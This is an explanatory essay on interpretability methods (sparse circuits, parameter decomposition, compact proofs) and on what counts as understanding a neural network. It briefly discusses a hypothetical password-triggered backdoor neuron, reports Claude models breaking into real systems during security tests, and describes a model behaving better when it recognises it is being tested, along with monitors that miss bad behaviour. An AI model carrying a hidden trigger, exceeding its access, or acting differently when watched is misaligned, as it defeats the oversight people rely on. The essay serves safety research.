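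The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. That value determines which mark the model predicts.

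The explanation of another circuit also held for inputs outside the original task. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging the number of opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average, and the full model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

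Each of these circuits covers only one task, and together they don't explain the network. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections, of which the task uses nine. A full explanation of what these components do would have to cover the other 32 as well. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components the researchers left out of their account have another 1,217. They say this circuit would probably be difficult to trace without examples of the task, and someone explaining the whole network would have to trace it without them.

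Covering a whole network with such circuits would also take a long time. Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, and each took a researcher about a day. A network with 10 million nonzero weights would need at least 100,000 circuits of 100 weights each to include every weight. Single weights aren't always easy to understand either, since Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found no single short description for most of the nonzero weights in their sparse models.

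Size is another limit, because Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. These models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way. Gao and colleagues have begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with a translation between the two at each layer. When they changed the translated value for the type of quotation mark in a small ordinary model, it became much more likely to produce a single mark after a double one.

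According to Turner and colleagues, Drori repeated the weight-sparse experiment and found that the resulting circuits, though small and readable, can be unfaithful to how the model works.

### Removing connections after training

Removing weights from a finished network takes much less compute than training a sparse one, but it may not simplify what the network does. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights in DeiT-III and trained the remaining ones further to recover accuracy. The circuits for the 100 classes then contained about three and nine times fewer weights, roughly what removing weights evenly throughout the network would produce. But the average circuit still contained about the same share of the model's nodes (15.0% in the original model and between 15.6% and 15.9% in the pruned ones), and the circuits overlapped about as much as before.

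Zhang suggests that training with few weights can lead a network to organise its computation differently, while pruning only removes weights from an existing computation. This would explain why Gao and colleagues found smaller circuits and Zhang didn't, but the two studies also used different kinds of network and counted different things. Gao and colleagues counted connections, and by that measure Zhang's pruned circuits look much simpler too.

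Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, removed connections between tokens instead of weights. In an ordinary attention layer, every token can receive a little information from every earlier one. Their version has a gate for each pair of tokens, which is either open or shut, with a probability that depends on both tokens. Further training then solves the following problem:

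make the expected number of open gates as small as possible, while keeping the loss at or below a target

A multiplier on the loss adjusts automatically during training, so the pressure to close gates increases when the model is doing better than the target and eases when it is doing worse.

| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Connections still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
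| OLMo (7 billion parameters) | 2.24 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

In a text of 64 tokens, each token can receive information from itself or any earlier token. This gives 2,080 possible connections per attention head, and 0.22% of them would be about five. Circuits for particular tasks needed up to four times fewer components and up to 100 times fewer connections between them.

The gates depend on the text, so these percentages are per-input shares. A head that uses five connections in each text may use different ones every time, and the rule for opening the gates is part of the explanation. But there is some evidence that these circuits hold for more than one sentence. Draye and colleagues chose components both by their effect on a single pair of sentences and by their average effect over many variants of a task, and the results were largely consistent. However, this comparison was within one task,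 and the circuits describe the retrained model, which may work quite differently from the original.

### Splitting a network into parts that sum to it

Parameter decomposition leaves the trained network unchanged and looks for a way to split its weights into parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) credits the idea to Braun and colleagues and makes three demands of the parts:

- They add up to the network's own weights.
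- As few as possible are necessary to reproduce the network's behaviour on any one input.
- Each is as simple as possible.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes how a lookup table can meet all three demands. The table has a simple part for each input in the training data, which gives the right output on that input and is labelled necessary only there. One more part, never labelled necessary, makes the parts sum to the network's weights. Each input then needs only one part, but the parts explain nothing about how the network works.

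The VPD method therefore adds a fourth requirement, that removing any combination of the unnecessary parts, wholly or partly, must leave the output nearly unchanged. The made-up parts fail this test because leaving a few thousand of them switched on would ruin the output.

The same demand allows explanations to be merged. Suppose that on one input, part A adds 5 to the score of some word and part B subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so an explanation of that input could leave both out. On another input, A is needed but B is not. The merged explanation contains A without B, so the score on the first input is wrong by 5. Under the fourth demand, A and B both count as necessary on the first input, because removing either alone changes the output. The explanation of that input is longer, but it still works after the merger.

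None of the four demands penalises the total number of parts directly.

| Demand | Number of parts per input | Total number of parts |
|---|---|---|
| They add up to the network | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Few are necessary on any input | Lowers it | No direct effect |
| Each is simple | No direct effect | Tends to raise it |
| The unnecessary ones can go in any combination | Can raise it | Limits it by preventing copies and memorised cases |

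Requiring simple parts can increase the total number of parts, because a complicated part may have to be split. VPD's penalty for a part that is necessary on n tokens is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). With a constant of 1, a part that is necessary on 1,000 tokens has a penalty of about 9,970. If it is split into two parts that are each necessary on 500 tokens, their combined penalty is about 8,970, although the average number of necessary parts per token is the same. Bushnaq and colleagues added this penalty because some parts seemed to do two unrelated jobs.

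### What the parts look like

VPD splits each weight matrix W into parts built from two lists of numbers:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far the incoming activations point along v and adds that much u to the output. A separate network estimates which parts are necessary for each token. Training keeps the necessary parts on and sets the others to strengths between 0 and 1, some random and some chosen to do as much damage as possible.

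Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 ended up in use, and an average of 205 were necessary per token. Some parts recur on almost every token. For example, one pair, active on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, directs attention to the preceding tokens in several attention heads. A reader who learns what this pair does can use that knowledge in nearly every later explanation.

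They also repeated the training with half, twice and four times as many components allowed. In all four versions, between 6,500 and 7,000 components were in use, by a different definition of use from the one that gave 9,972. In transcoders for the same model, by contrast, the number of features in use grew nearly in proportion to dictionary size. The stable component count is the best evidence so far that the total can depend on the network and not mainly on how many components the designer allows, though it comes from small models.

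The explanations are less accurate than the full set of parts:

| Parts switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| The necessary ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the necessary ones | 2.94 | 12% |

The last row is the relevant one for someone reading an explanation of a single token. The parts named in such explanations predict text only as well as the network did after 12% of its training.

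The merging guarantee is also incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts that would do the most damage. The damage, measured by KL divergence (zero if two sets of predictions are identical), was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations still badly damage the output. Merging ordinary explanations doesn't involve a search for the worst case, and setting the parts to random strengths does fairly little harm. Still, the researchers say it is unclear whether their parts are robust enough for explanations to add up. They don't aim for complete robustness, because someone searching hard enough could always exploit tiny amounts of interference that hardly matter in practice.

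According to the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the importance of these tests casts some doubt on subnetworks found by other methods. A circuit that works when every part outside it is set to its average value might not work when only some of those parts are.

The whole description is long even though it has a modest number of parts. Each of the 9,972 parts consists of between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, so together they take between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with about 28 million in the matrices they describe. The advantage is that people can describe many of the parts in words, but the parts interact in ways that Bushnaq and colleagues have not yet explained.

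### Larger models

The post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says the approach is more or less ready for models that people care about. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026), from a rival group, gives some reason for doubt. It tested VPD on one weight matrix in each of three existing models. A language model saw four texts on which one part was active and a fifth on which a different part was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

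| Model | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen3 8B | 22% | 57% |

VPD normally splits all the matrices together, so testing it on one matrix at a time may put it at a disadvantage. But if its parts are recognised no more often than chance in a model with two billion parameters, it will need changes before it can explain such a model.

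Cao and colleagues' method ties each part to a feature of an SAE-like network and switches the part on only when the feature is active. Training compares the parts' combined output with the matrix's output, which gives a more direct signal than comparing the model's final predictions. The method doesn't require the parts to add up to the network's weights or to be removable in any combination. They tried adding these requirements and found mixed or negative effects.

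Dropping the demands makes it easier to get readable parts from larger models, but removes the protection against splitting and the guarantee that explanations can be merged. The largest model that Cao and colleagues decomposed completely is GPT-2 small, with 72 matrices and 442,368 parts. Written in full, those parts contain about a billion numbers, 12 times as many as the matrices they describe.

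## What a claim about every input requires

Even if explanations of single inputs could be combined perfectly, the result would cover only the inputs that someone had explained. Researchers can test the claim "Haiku answered 'Austin' because its Texas features were active" by changing those features on that one prompt. But the claim "The model never helps anyone build a weapon" covers every possible prompt, including those nobody has written yet.

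Explaining individual inputs, however many, cannot by itself prove a claim about every input. Suppose someone modifies a network by adding a neuron that fires only if the prompt contains a certain 20-character password, and that makes the model obey any request when it fires. On every prompt without the password, the neuron's activation is zero, so the modified network has the same attribution graphs as the original. A researcher with a million graphs from such prompts couldn't tell which network they came from.

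A claim about every input therefore needs a limit on what can happen on the remaining inputs. Random sampling gives an upper bound on how often failures happen. If a model doesn't fail on any of a million randomly chosen prompts, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below three in a million. But a rate of three in a million would still mean 3,000 failures in a billion prompts, and the bound doesn't apply when someone searches for a prompt that makes the model fail.

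Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one such search. During security tests, Claude models had broken into real systems on four occasions. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first search flagged. The search turned up the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is good evidence about those transcripts, but it doesn't rule out a fifth incident in a situation that none of them covers.

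Claims about all cases are easy to check when a model is short and complete. Rudin's four-line arrest model never predicts an arrest for anyone over 23 with three or fewer prior offences, and a reader can confirm this from the four lines alone. For a neural network, the equivalent is a proof based on the weights.

### Proving that a small network works

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues wrote such proofs for a very small transformer with one attention head and no MLP layers. The model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

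Each proof combines a calculation, which produces a number from the network's weights, with a mathematical argument that this number can never be higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A calculation that always produces zero gives a valid but useless proof. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. But every number added to the list multiplies the number of inputs by 64, and Gross and colleagues chose lists of four because they couldn't feasibly check longer ones this way.

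The shorter proofs use an explanation of how the network finds the largest number. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. If the list contains 21, 20 and two much smaller numbers, 21 gets about 77% of the weight and 20 gets nearly all the rest, so the network outputs 21. Copying is unreliable only for numbers up to about 6, and only one list in 7,000 has no number above 6.

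The first shortcut uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the largest number in a list is 50, the last is 40 and the other two are 20 and 31. The effect of 20 and 31 together lies between the effects of lists that contain only one of them. So if the network is right on every simpler list that keeps 50 as the largest number and 40 as the last, and uses at most one of the other two values, it must be right on the original list too. The proof therefore needs to check only combinations of three numbers, assuming the worst possible order for each.

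Even shorter proofs avoid checking all combinations of three by using the whole account of how the network works, including the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number and hardly at all on the last number in the list. The table shows average results for the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
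| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Check combinations of two | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with attention simplified to one direction | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The last column is the number of values that someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the proof is right about the network's structure. It is close to a total count. A proof that checks every input leaves 64 output scores to look up for each of the 64⁴ inputs, as in a lookup table. Understanding the network reduces the number of values by a factor of more than 100,000.

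The table also shows that shorter proofs guarantee less accuracy. The first shortcut cuts the work by a factor of four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Cutting the work by another factor of 16 lowers it by 25 points. The networks are equally accurate in every row, so these drops measure how much of that accuracy the proof fails to establish.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 kinds of proof and found the same trade-off throughout. They also found that better explanations give better proofs of the same length. Across the 151 networks, proofs based on the one-direction account of attention tended to establish a higher accuracy when the network fit that account more closely. In the clearest case, the closeness of the fit explained about 41% of the variation in that accuracy.

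Even a good proof of this kind doesn't show that the network never fails. A proved accuracy of 95.3% allows errors on nearly 800,000 of the possible lists. The full check shows that the average network gets about 13,000 wrong.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for any explanation of how a network works, because the proof's length measures the explanation's simplicity and the proved accuracy measures how well it fits. It lists two later papers that use the method, Wu et al. (2024) and Jaburi et al. (2025). Gross and colleagues studied networks much simpler than any language model, and they say their proofs didn't lead to any new kind of insight into those networks.

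### Why small errors add up

The short proofs lose accuracy because they have to assume the worst about whatever they don't calculate exactly. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms that both depend on a number y. If y is 1, the terms are 0 and 10, and if y is 2, they are 10 and 0. The sum is always 10. Finding the minimum of each term separately saves time but gives 0 + 0 = 0, which is a correct lower limit but too low to be useful. Gross and colleagues recovered much of this loss by moving the part of the second term that depends on y into the first before taking the minimums. Without this step, the accuracy established by the proof that checks combinations of two numbers falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

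That repair depends on knowing how the terms are related. Nobody knows this for most of the small errors an explanation leaves. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which adds or subtracts 0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1, but if they all have the same sign, the total is 1. A model whose correct answer leads by 0.5 will almost always be right, but a researcher who knows only the size of each effect can't prove the model right on any input.

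Worst-case error grows further when matrices are multiplied. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices, and Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each one to a single direction before multiplying. The error in each matrix was small, but the worst possible combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof established nothing useful. If each layer of a deep network could double the error it receives, ten layers could multiply it by 1,024.

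Explanations of single cases avoid this problem because the researcher can measure the errors. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, add back the exact error at each layer for the prompt they are studying. Someone making a claim about every prompt must instead know why the errors are small, so an explanation's accuracy on every tested input isn't enough to support a guarantee.

Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short, readable reason why the errors don't build up. They suggest estimating the typical error instead of proving a limit on the worst one. That might work for average accuracy, but it is less reassuring for rare failures, which may happen precisely on the inputs where the errors are all in the same direction.

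### When the global question is easier

Whether a proof about all inputs is harder to find than an explanation of one depends on the question. Computer scientists compare such questions by how the work grows with the size of the model. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. Nobody knows a method that fast for NP-hard problems, and most researchers believe none exists.

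A well-studied question is which input variables are enough to determine a prediction. Rudin's arrest model predicts an arrest for someone with five prior offences whatever their age or sex, so one variable is enough. For a 30-year-old with two prior offences, two variables are needed, age and prior offences. These are per-input counts. The total count is three, because a set that is enough for every possible person must include all three variables.

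*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies a looser version, in which the chosen variables only have to preserve the prediction with a certain probability when the others vary at random. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a job or a guarantor. Half of all applicants have a job and, independently, half have a guarantor. The table shows how likely the decision is to stay the same, first for an applicant with a guarantor but no job, then on average over all applicants.

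| Variables held fixed | This applicant | Average applicant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 62.5% |
| Job | 50% | 75% |
| Guarantor | 100% | 75% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

For this applicant, who has no job, fixing job status lowers the probability from 75% to 50%. Averaged over all applicants, the probability never falls when another variable is fixed, and Bassan and colleagues prove this in general. An algorithm can therefore start with all the variables fixed and try removing each in turn, keeping the removal if the average still meets the target. After one pass, removing any remaining variable would miss the target. The same algorithm can fail for a single applicant, because a set that misses the target may contain a smaller set that meets it. If the target is 70%, for example, fixing nothing meets it but fixing only job status does not.

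For decision trees, the standard example of an interpretable model, finding a set of variables from which none can be removed is NP-hard for a single prediction, but takes only polynomial time for the average over all inputs.

Bassan and colleagues prove the same contrast for neural networks, provided that the average is over a fixed dataset. But a set of variables that preserves 95% of the predictions in that dataset may fail on the other 5%, and it is not guaranteed to work on new inputs. The strict version, which Bassan, Amir and Katz studied in 2024, covers every possible input, because the variables left out can never affect a prediction. According to the 2026 paper, the strict answer often includes nearly all the variables, so the reader learns little from it.

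Building a model from small parts, or from few parts, does not guarantee that its individual predictions are easy to explain. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied models that combine the votes of several smaller models. With many decision trees, finding explanations is intractable even when each tree is tiny. With only a few trees, several kinds of explanation can be found in polynomial time. For a single linear model, it is easy to find the smallest set of variables that determines a prediction, but finding explanations becomes intractable when just two linear models are combined. These results are about worst-case computation, and a person might still find two linear models easier to read than a large tree.

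### The case for understanding everything

Research groups disagree about how much of a network they need to understand, partly because they want to make different kinds of claims. Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, argues for complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which presents Gao's own views, not those of OpenAI's interpretability team.

Gao compares studying a model's behaviour to finding a fault in a program by making it print messages, each of which gives a little information, while the overall picture can mislead. Understanding the mechanism is like using a debugger, which quickly shows which assumptions were wrong. This understanding matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model may be scheming (only pretending to share its developers' aims). Gao also expects future AI systems to be very different from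 current ones. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

As evidence of progress, Gao points to a 2022 circuit that used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. The newer sparse circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, though only in models trained to be sparse. Gao accepts that randomly chosen neurons and connections in those models are much harder to understand than those in the published circuits. Every current method also scores zero on the strongest tests that researchers can think of, which Gao takes as a sign that there is plenty of room to measure progress.

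This programme needs a global account. One reader of Gao's post doubted that anyone could produce one, because AI systems contain more detail than a person can hold in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question wouldn't solve this, since being certain of the answer requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model, such as the password neuron, overturns it. Another reader replied that full understanding is still worth pursuing because partial methods are inherently limited. If developers train a model until a detector stops finding bad behaviour, they may teach the model to hide that behaviour from the detector.

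### The turn to practical uses

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from complete reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they were disappointed by progress toward it, including their own. Besides the errors that SAEs leave and the cost of building interpretable models, they point out that models often compensate when researchers ablate a component, which makes the results hard to interpret. The team thinks most researchers would achieve more by choosing a concrete task and measuring whether they have solved it, though it doesn't say that ambitious work should stop.

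Their main example comes from Anthropic. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the company's existing safety tests, its rate of bad behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. SAE features did no better than this simple method.

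That use needs neither a per-input account nor a global one, because the researchers could measure how the subtraction affected the test results without explaining any single answer or listing the model's components. The measurement showed that the 0% was misleading, and a few counterexamples are enough to show that. The claim that a model is safe covers all cases, and subtracting one direction can't establish it.

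The team also tested their prediction that classifiers built from a few SAE features would be more reliable than ordinary ones on data unlike their training data, and found it was mostly false. They still find SAEs useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. This is a per-input use because the researcher looks at which features are active in particular cases.

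Anthropic's team, which built the largest attribution graphs, has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully through their components. It now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring models for bad intentions they don't state. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their writing reveals less.

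Finding a cause requires a per-input account. In the four break-ins, investigators want to know what the model took its situation to be when it acted, and other prompts matter only as comparisons. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool suited to this. One language model describes an activation in words, another tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

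This explanation has no dictionary of features because the description can be any text, so its total count has no useful limit. Its selection rule is an entire language model. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true to the model's reasoning, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. That may be enough for an investigation of one incident.

Monitoring needs less explanation but more reliability. A monitor only has to raise an alarm, so its users may not need to know how the model works. But anyone who takes the absence of an alarm as a sign of safety is relying on the claim that the monitor doesn't miss bad behaviour on any input. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of incidents. If its misses are independent, the chance of it missing ten incidents in a row is one in ten billion. But if it relies on a feature that stays off whenever a more specific one is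 on, as in feature absorption, it could miss all ten for the same reason.

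## Whether a vast explanation made of small pieces is understanding

Suppose researchers had a perfect dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It would have 30 million features, each with one fixed meaning, with about 235 active on any token, and it would leave no error. Researchers could explain any single answer with a short list of parts, but reading the whole dictionary at one minute per feature would take about 250 working years. Whether anyone would then understand Haiku depends on what understanding is, which philosophers have long debated.

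### Understanding an event and understanding a subject

Philosophers distinguish understanding why something happened from understanding a subject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* calls the understanding of a subject "objectual" and gives examples from the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, such as understanding the presidency or politics. Kvanvig says that objectual understanding requires grasping how the pieces of information about the subject are connected, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021).

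Understanding why something happened can take very little. *Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) gives the example of a six-year-old who understands why her father is late once she hears that his meeting ran long. Wilkenfeld reports that some philosophers require more. Alison Hills thinks a person must be able to follow, construct and modify the explanation, and Stephen Grimm thinks they must see how changing one thing would change another. But these abilities concern only one event and a few variations on it. When researchers swapped Haiku's Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". They had an explanation of this kind, and the size of the dictionary made no difference to it.

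The per-input count determines how many parts a person has to grasp to understand why a model gave one answer. The total count matters for understanding the model as a subject. Carter and Gordon say that wider subjects tend to be more demanding because people must believe more propositions and grasp the relations between them.

The two kinds of understanding overlap, because explaining a particular fact sometimes requires a general one. In *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure*, Kitcher (1989) imagines a city where, over a century, about 1.04 boys are born for every girl. The right explanation is that natural selection favours roughly equal numbers at reproductive age, and more boys than girls die before then. A complete causal history of every conception and pregnancy would be the wrong explanation, even if every piece of it were true, because it would not include this general reason.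 Similarly, a million attribution graphs could each trace one of a model's answers correctly without showing the general reason why the model answers as it does.

### Fewer unexplained facts

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argued that scientific understanding always comes from reducing the total number of facts we have to accept without a reason. Physicists explain the relation between a gas's pressure, volume and temperature by saying that gases consist of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. If that were all, Friedman says, they would only have replaced one unexplained fact with another. But the same laws also explain how gases diffuse, how much heat they absorb, how planets orbit and how objects fall, so physicists have one unexplained fact to accept instead of five. Friedman calls this kind of understanding "global rather than local" because it doesn't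 come from anything special about a single explanation.

Someone could cheat by joining the five laws with "and" and calling the result one law. Friedman therefore counts a statement as several if it is equivalent to several statements that people could have grounds to accept independently. Let A be the set of such consequences of a law S, and let card(A) be the smallest number of indivisible statements that say the same as A. Roughly, S explains its consequences if

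card(A ∪ {S}) < card(A)

For the five laws, card(A) is 5. Adding the laws of mechanics lowers that number, because all five laws follow from them. Adding the joined statement leaves it at 5, since someone can have good evidence about planets and none about gases. By the same rule, a lookup table with 1,000 entries counts as 1,000 facts, because evidence for one entry is not evidence for another.

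The theory's weak point is the idea of independent grounds. Friedman admits he has little to say about it, and *Explanation = Unification?* (2022) raises serious objections to how the theory uses it.

Kitcher counts patterns of argument instead of facts. A pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them. For example, in "organisms with two copies of A develop P", A must be a variant of a gene and P a trait. A set of patterns explains more if it yields more conclusions, contains fewer patterns, and is stricter about what can fill the blanks. Without the demand for strictness, a single pattern loose enough to fit any argument would explain the most. A pattern can also be so strict that it fits only one argument, like an entry in a lookup table. Similarly, a feature can be so loose that it fires on nearly all text, or so strict that it fires on a single sentence.

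Kitcher also requires people to accept a pattern wherever it applies. Someone who uses a pattern to explain the path of Mars can't reject the same argument for Venus. Feature absorption violates this requirement when a feature for words that start with S stays off for "short".

A theory that counted only the total would sometimes favour the wrong explanation, though. Wilkenfeld recounts an objection by Paul Humphreys that involves the Sheffer stroke, a logical connective. The formula p|q means that p and q are not both true, and logicians can use the stroke to replace all the ordinary connectives:

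| Ordinary form | With the Sheffer stroke |
|---|---|
| not p | p\|p |
| p and q | (p\|q)\|(p\|q) |
| p or q | (p\|p)\|(q\|q) |

Reducing the total number of parts can make a system harder to understand. The Sheffer stroke replaces three logical connectives with one, but "p and q" then needs three strokes instead of one "and", and people understand such systems less well. SAE designers make the opposite trade when they enlarge the dictionary so that fewer features are active on each input.

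*Unification and the Myth of Purely Reductive Understanding* (2020) objects more generally that views like Friedman's don't give an acceptable account of how explanation leads to understanding. Wilkenfeld tries to fill this gap by starting from what a person can do with a short description.

### What a lookup table lacks

According to Wilkenfeld, one person understands something better than another if the first can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. The person must be able to use the representation, which rules out the Sheffer stroke for most of us. Wilkenfeld knew a graduate student who memorised an entire proof for an exam. If the student had forgotten one step, he would have been lost, while an experienced logician could have rebuilt it from a few principles.

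Every entry in a lookup table is like a step in that student's proof. The table has the lowest possible per-input count, but its entries don't depend on each other, so the others don't help to restore one that is erased. For Friedman each entry is a separate unexplained fact, for Kitcher it is a pattern with one instance, and for Wilkenfeld the table compresses nothing.

A table can fail to provide understanding even when it covers every possible case. A table with 1,000 entries can't handle new cases, but the small transformer that picks the largest of four numbers has about 16.8 million possible inputs, and a table could list its answer to each one. Someone could even use that table to answer Grimm's questions about what would happen if one of the numbers were different, since the changed input is just another entry. If they had only the table, they still wouldn't understand what the network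 does. They would begin to understand when they noticed that the answer is almost always the largest number, and after that they would hardly need the table.

### Large things that people do understand

People understand many things that they can't hold in mind at once. An adult knows tens of thousands of words, and lawyers and programmers work with legal codes and programs that nobody could recite. *Understanding and Its Role in Inquiry* (Rancourt, 2016) holds that a person understands a subject if they can extract the relevant information and use it to answer questions about the subject. By that standard, a lawyer who can find the right sections and apply them understands the legal code.

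The parts of these large systems depend on each other, unlike the entries in a lookup table. A word means much the same thing in thousands of sentences. A definition at the start of a law applies wherever the term appears, and a programmer who learns what a function does can rely on that wherever the program calls it. If one section of a tax code were lost, a reader could often guess roughly what it said from the sections that refer to it.

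Wilkenfeld makes a similar point about heat. To understand heat as the motion of molecules, a person needs the general principles and some ability to work out the details, but usually not all the equations of statistical mechanics. Wilkenfeld also argues that when we say a person understands something, we must mean a mental state that fits in that person's head. If this is right, 30 million features can't be anyone's understanding of Haiku.

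A vast explanation made of small pieces could still help people understand a network. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes John Greco's distinction between the object of understanding and its vehicle. A map of Midtown Manhattan is a vehicle because it lets people grasp how the streets and landmarks are arranged, while Manhattan is the object. A list of every building's coordinates could contain the same information but would be far less useful. The question is then whether a large dictionary is more like the map or the list. *Compressing Graphs* (2023) proposes that what people have in mind when they understand something is both compressible and arranged as a graph, so by that account a short list without connections would not be enough either.

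Whether someone understands also depends on how much of the work they have to do. Wilkenfeld thinks that a scientist whose computer has just frozen still understands the theory behind the calculation, because the scientist knows what kind of result to expect. But someone who knows only which button starts the program doesn't understand much, and knowing whom to ask isn't understanding. A lawyer uses the structure of the legal code to find the relevant sections, whereas someone who explains a prompt with a transcoder types in the prompt and receives a list of features selected by the encoder. They may understand every feature on the list, but when it comes to selecting features, they are closer to the person who knows only which button to press.

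### One run and the whole algorithm

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three things that a person can know about a computer system:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules that turn inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in one run, on particular hardware with particular data.

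Creel argues that a person can have any of these without the others. When balloons carry telescopes high into the atmosphere, cosmic rays can flip bits in the data. Someone who knew the algorithm and the code perfectly would still have trouble finding that error without information about the particular run. Conversely, a person could follow every neuron's response to an image in a small neural network and predict how the network will classify it, but still not know how the network tells images apart in general.

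An attribution graph comes closest to run transparency, because it traces one prompt through the model. Creel argues that one traceable path doesn't make the whole system transparent. A program might have one path that anyone can follow, such as an input that immediately produces an error message, while the rest is too complicated to trace. Tracing more paths doesn't solve the problem, because there are infinitely many possible inputs, and a person who wanted to follow every path would need a map of the program to know when they had finished. Creel therefore cares about knowing how the parts relate, which a collection of single runs doesn't show.

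Some short explanations of single decisions don't describe a run. LIME, a method from 2016, fits a simple linear model to a system's behaviour near one case and reports the most important factors. For a medical system, it might report that sneezing and a headache without fatigue point to flu. Creel counts this as partial functional transparency because it gives a rough rule for similar cases. But the medical system doesn't use that linear model, so a doctor who reads the list learns little about how the system reached its diagnosis.

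Creel thinks partial transparency has some value. Google researchers generated pictures of what an image classifier associated with dumbbells, many of which included arms. The researchers suspected that the classifier had never seen a dumbbell without someone holding it, which they could correct with different training pictures. They found the fault without knowing how the network recognises dumbbells in general. Partial transparency may be enough for someone who wants to fix a particular problem.

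### A proof that nobody can survey

The dispute over the four-colour theorem is about a proof that people can check step by step but can't take in as a whole. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math* explains that in 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the infinitely many possible maps to a finite number of cases. These were still too many for a person to check, so a computer checked them, which took more than 1,000 hours.

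According to *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (2026), Appel and Haken's proof had 1,834 cases, each a particular arrangement of countries. The argument has a short outline. If some maps need five colours, one of them must be the smallest. Appel and Haken showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of the 1,834 arrangements. They used a computer to show that none of the arrangements can appear in it, so no map needs five colours.

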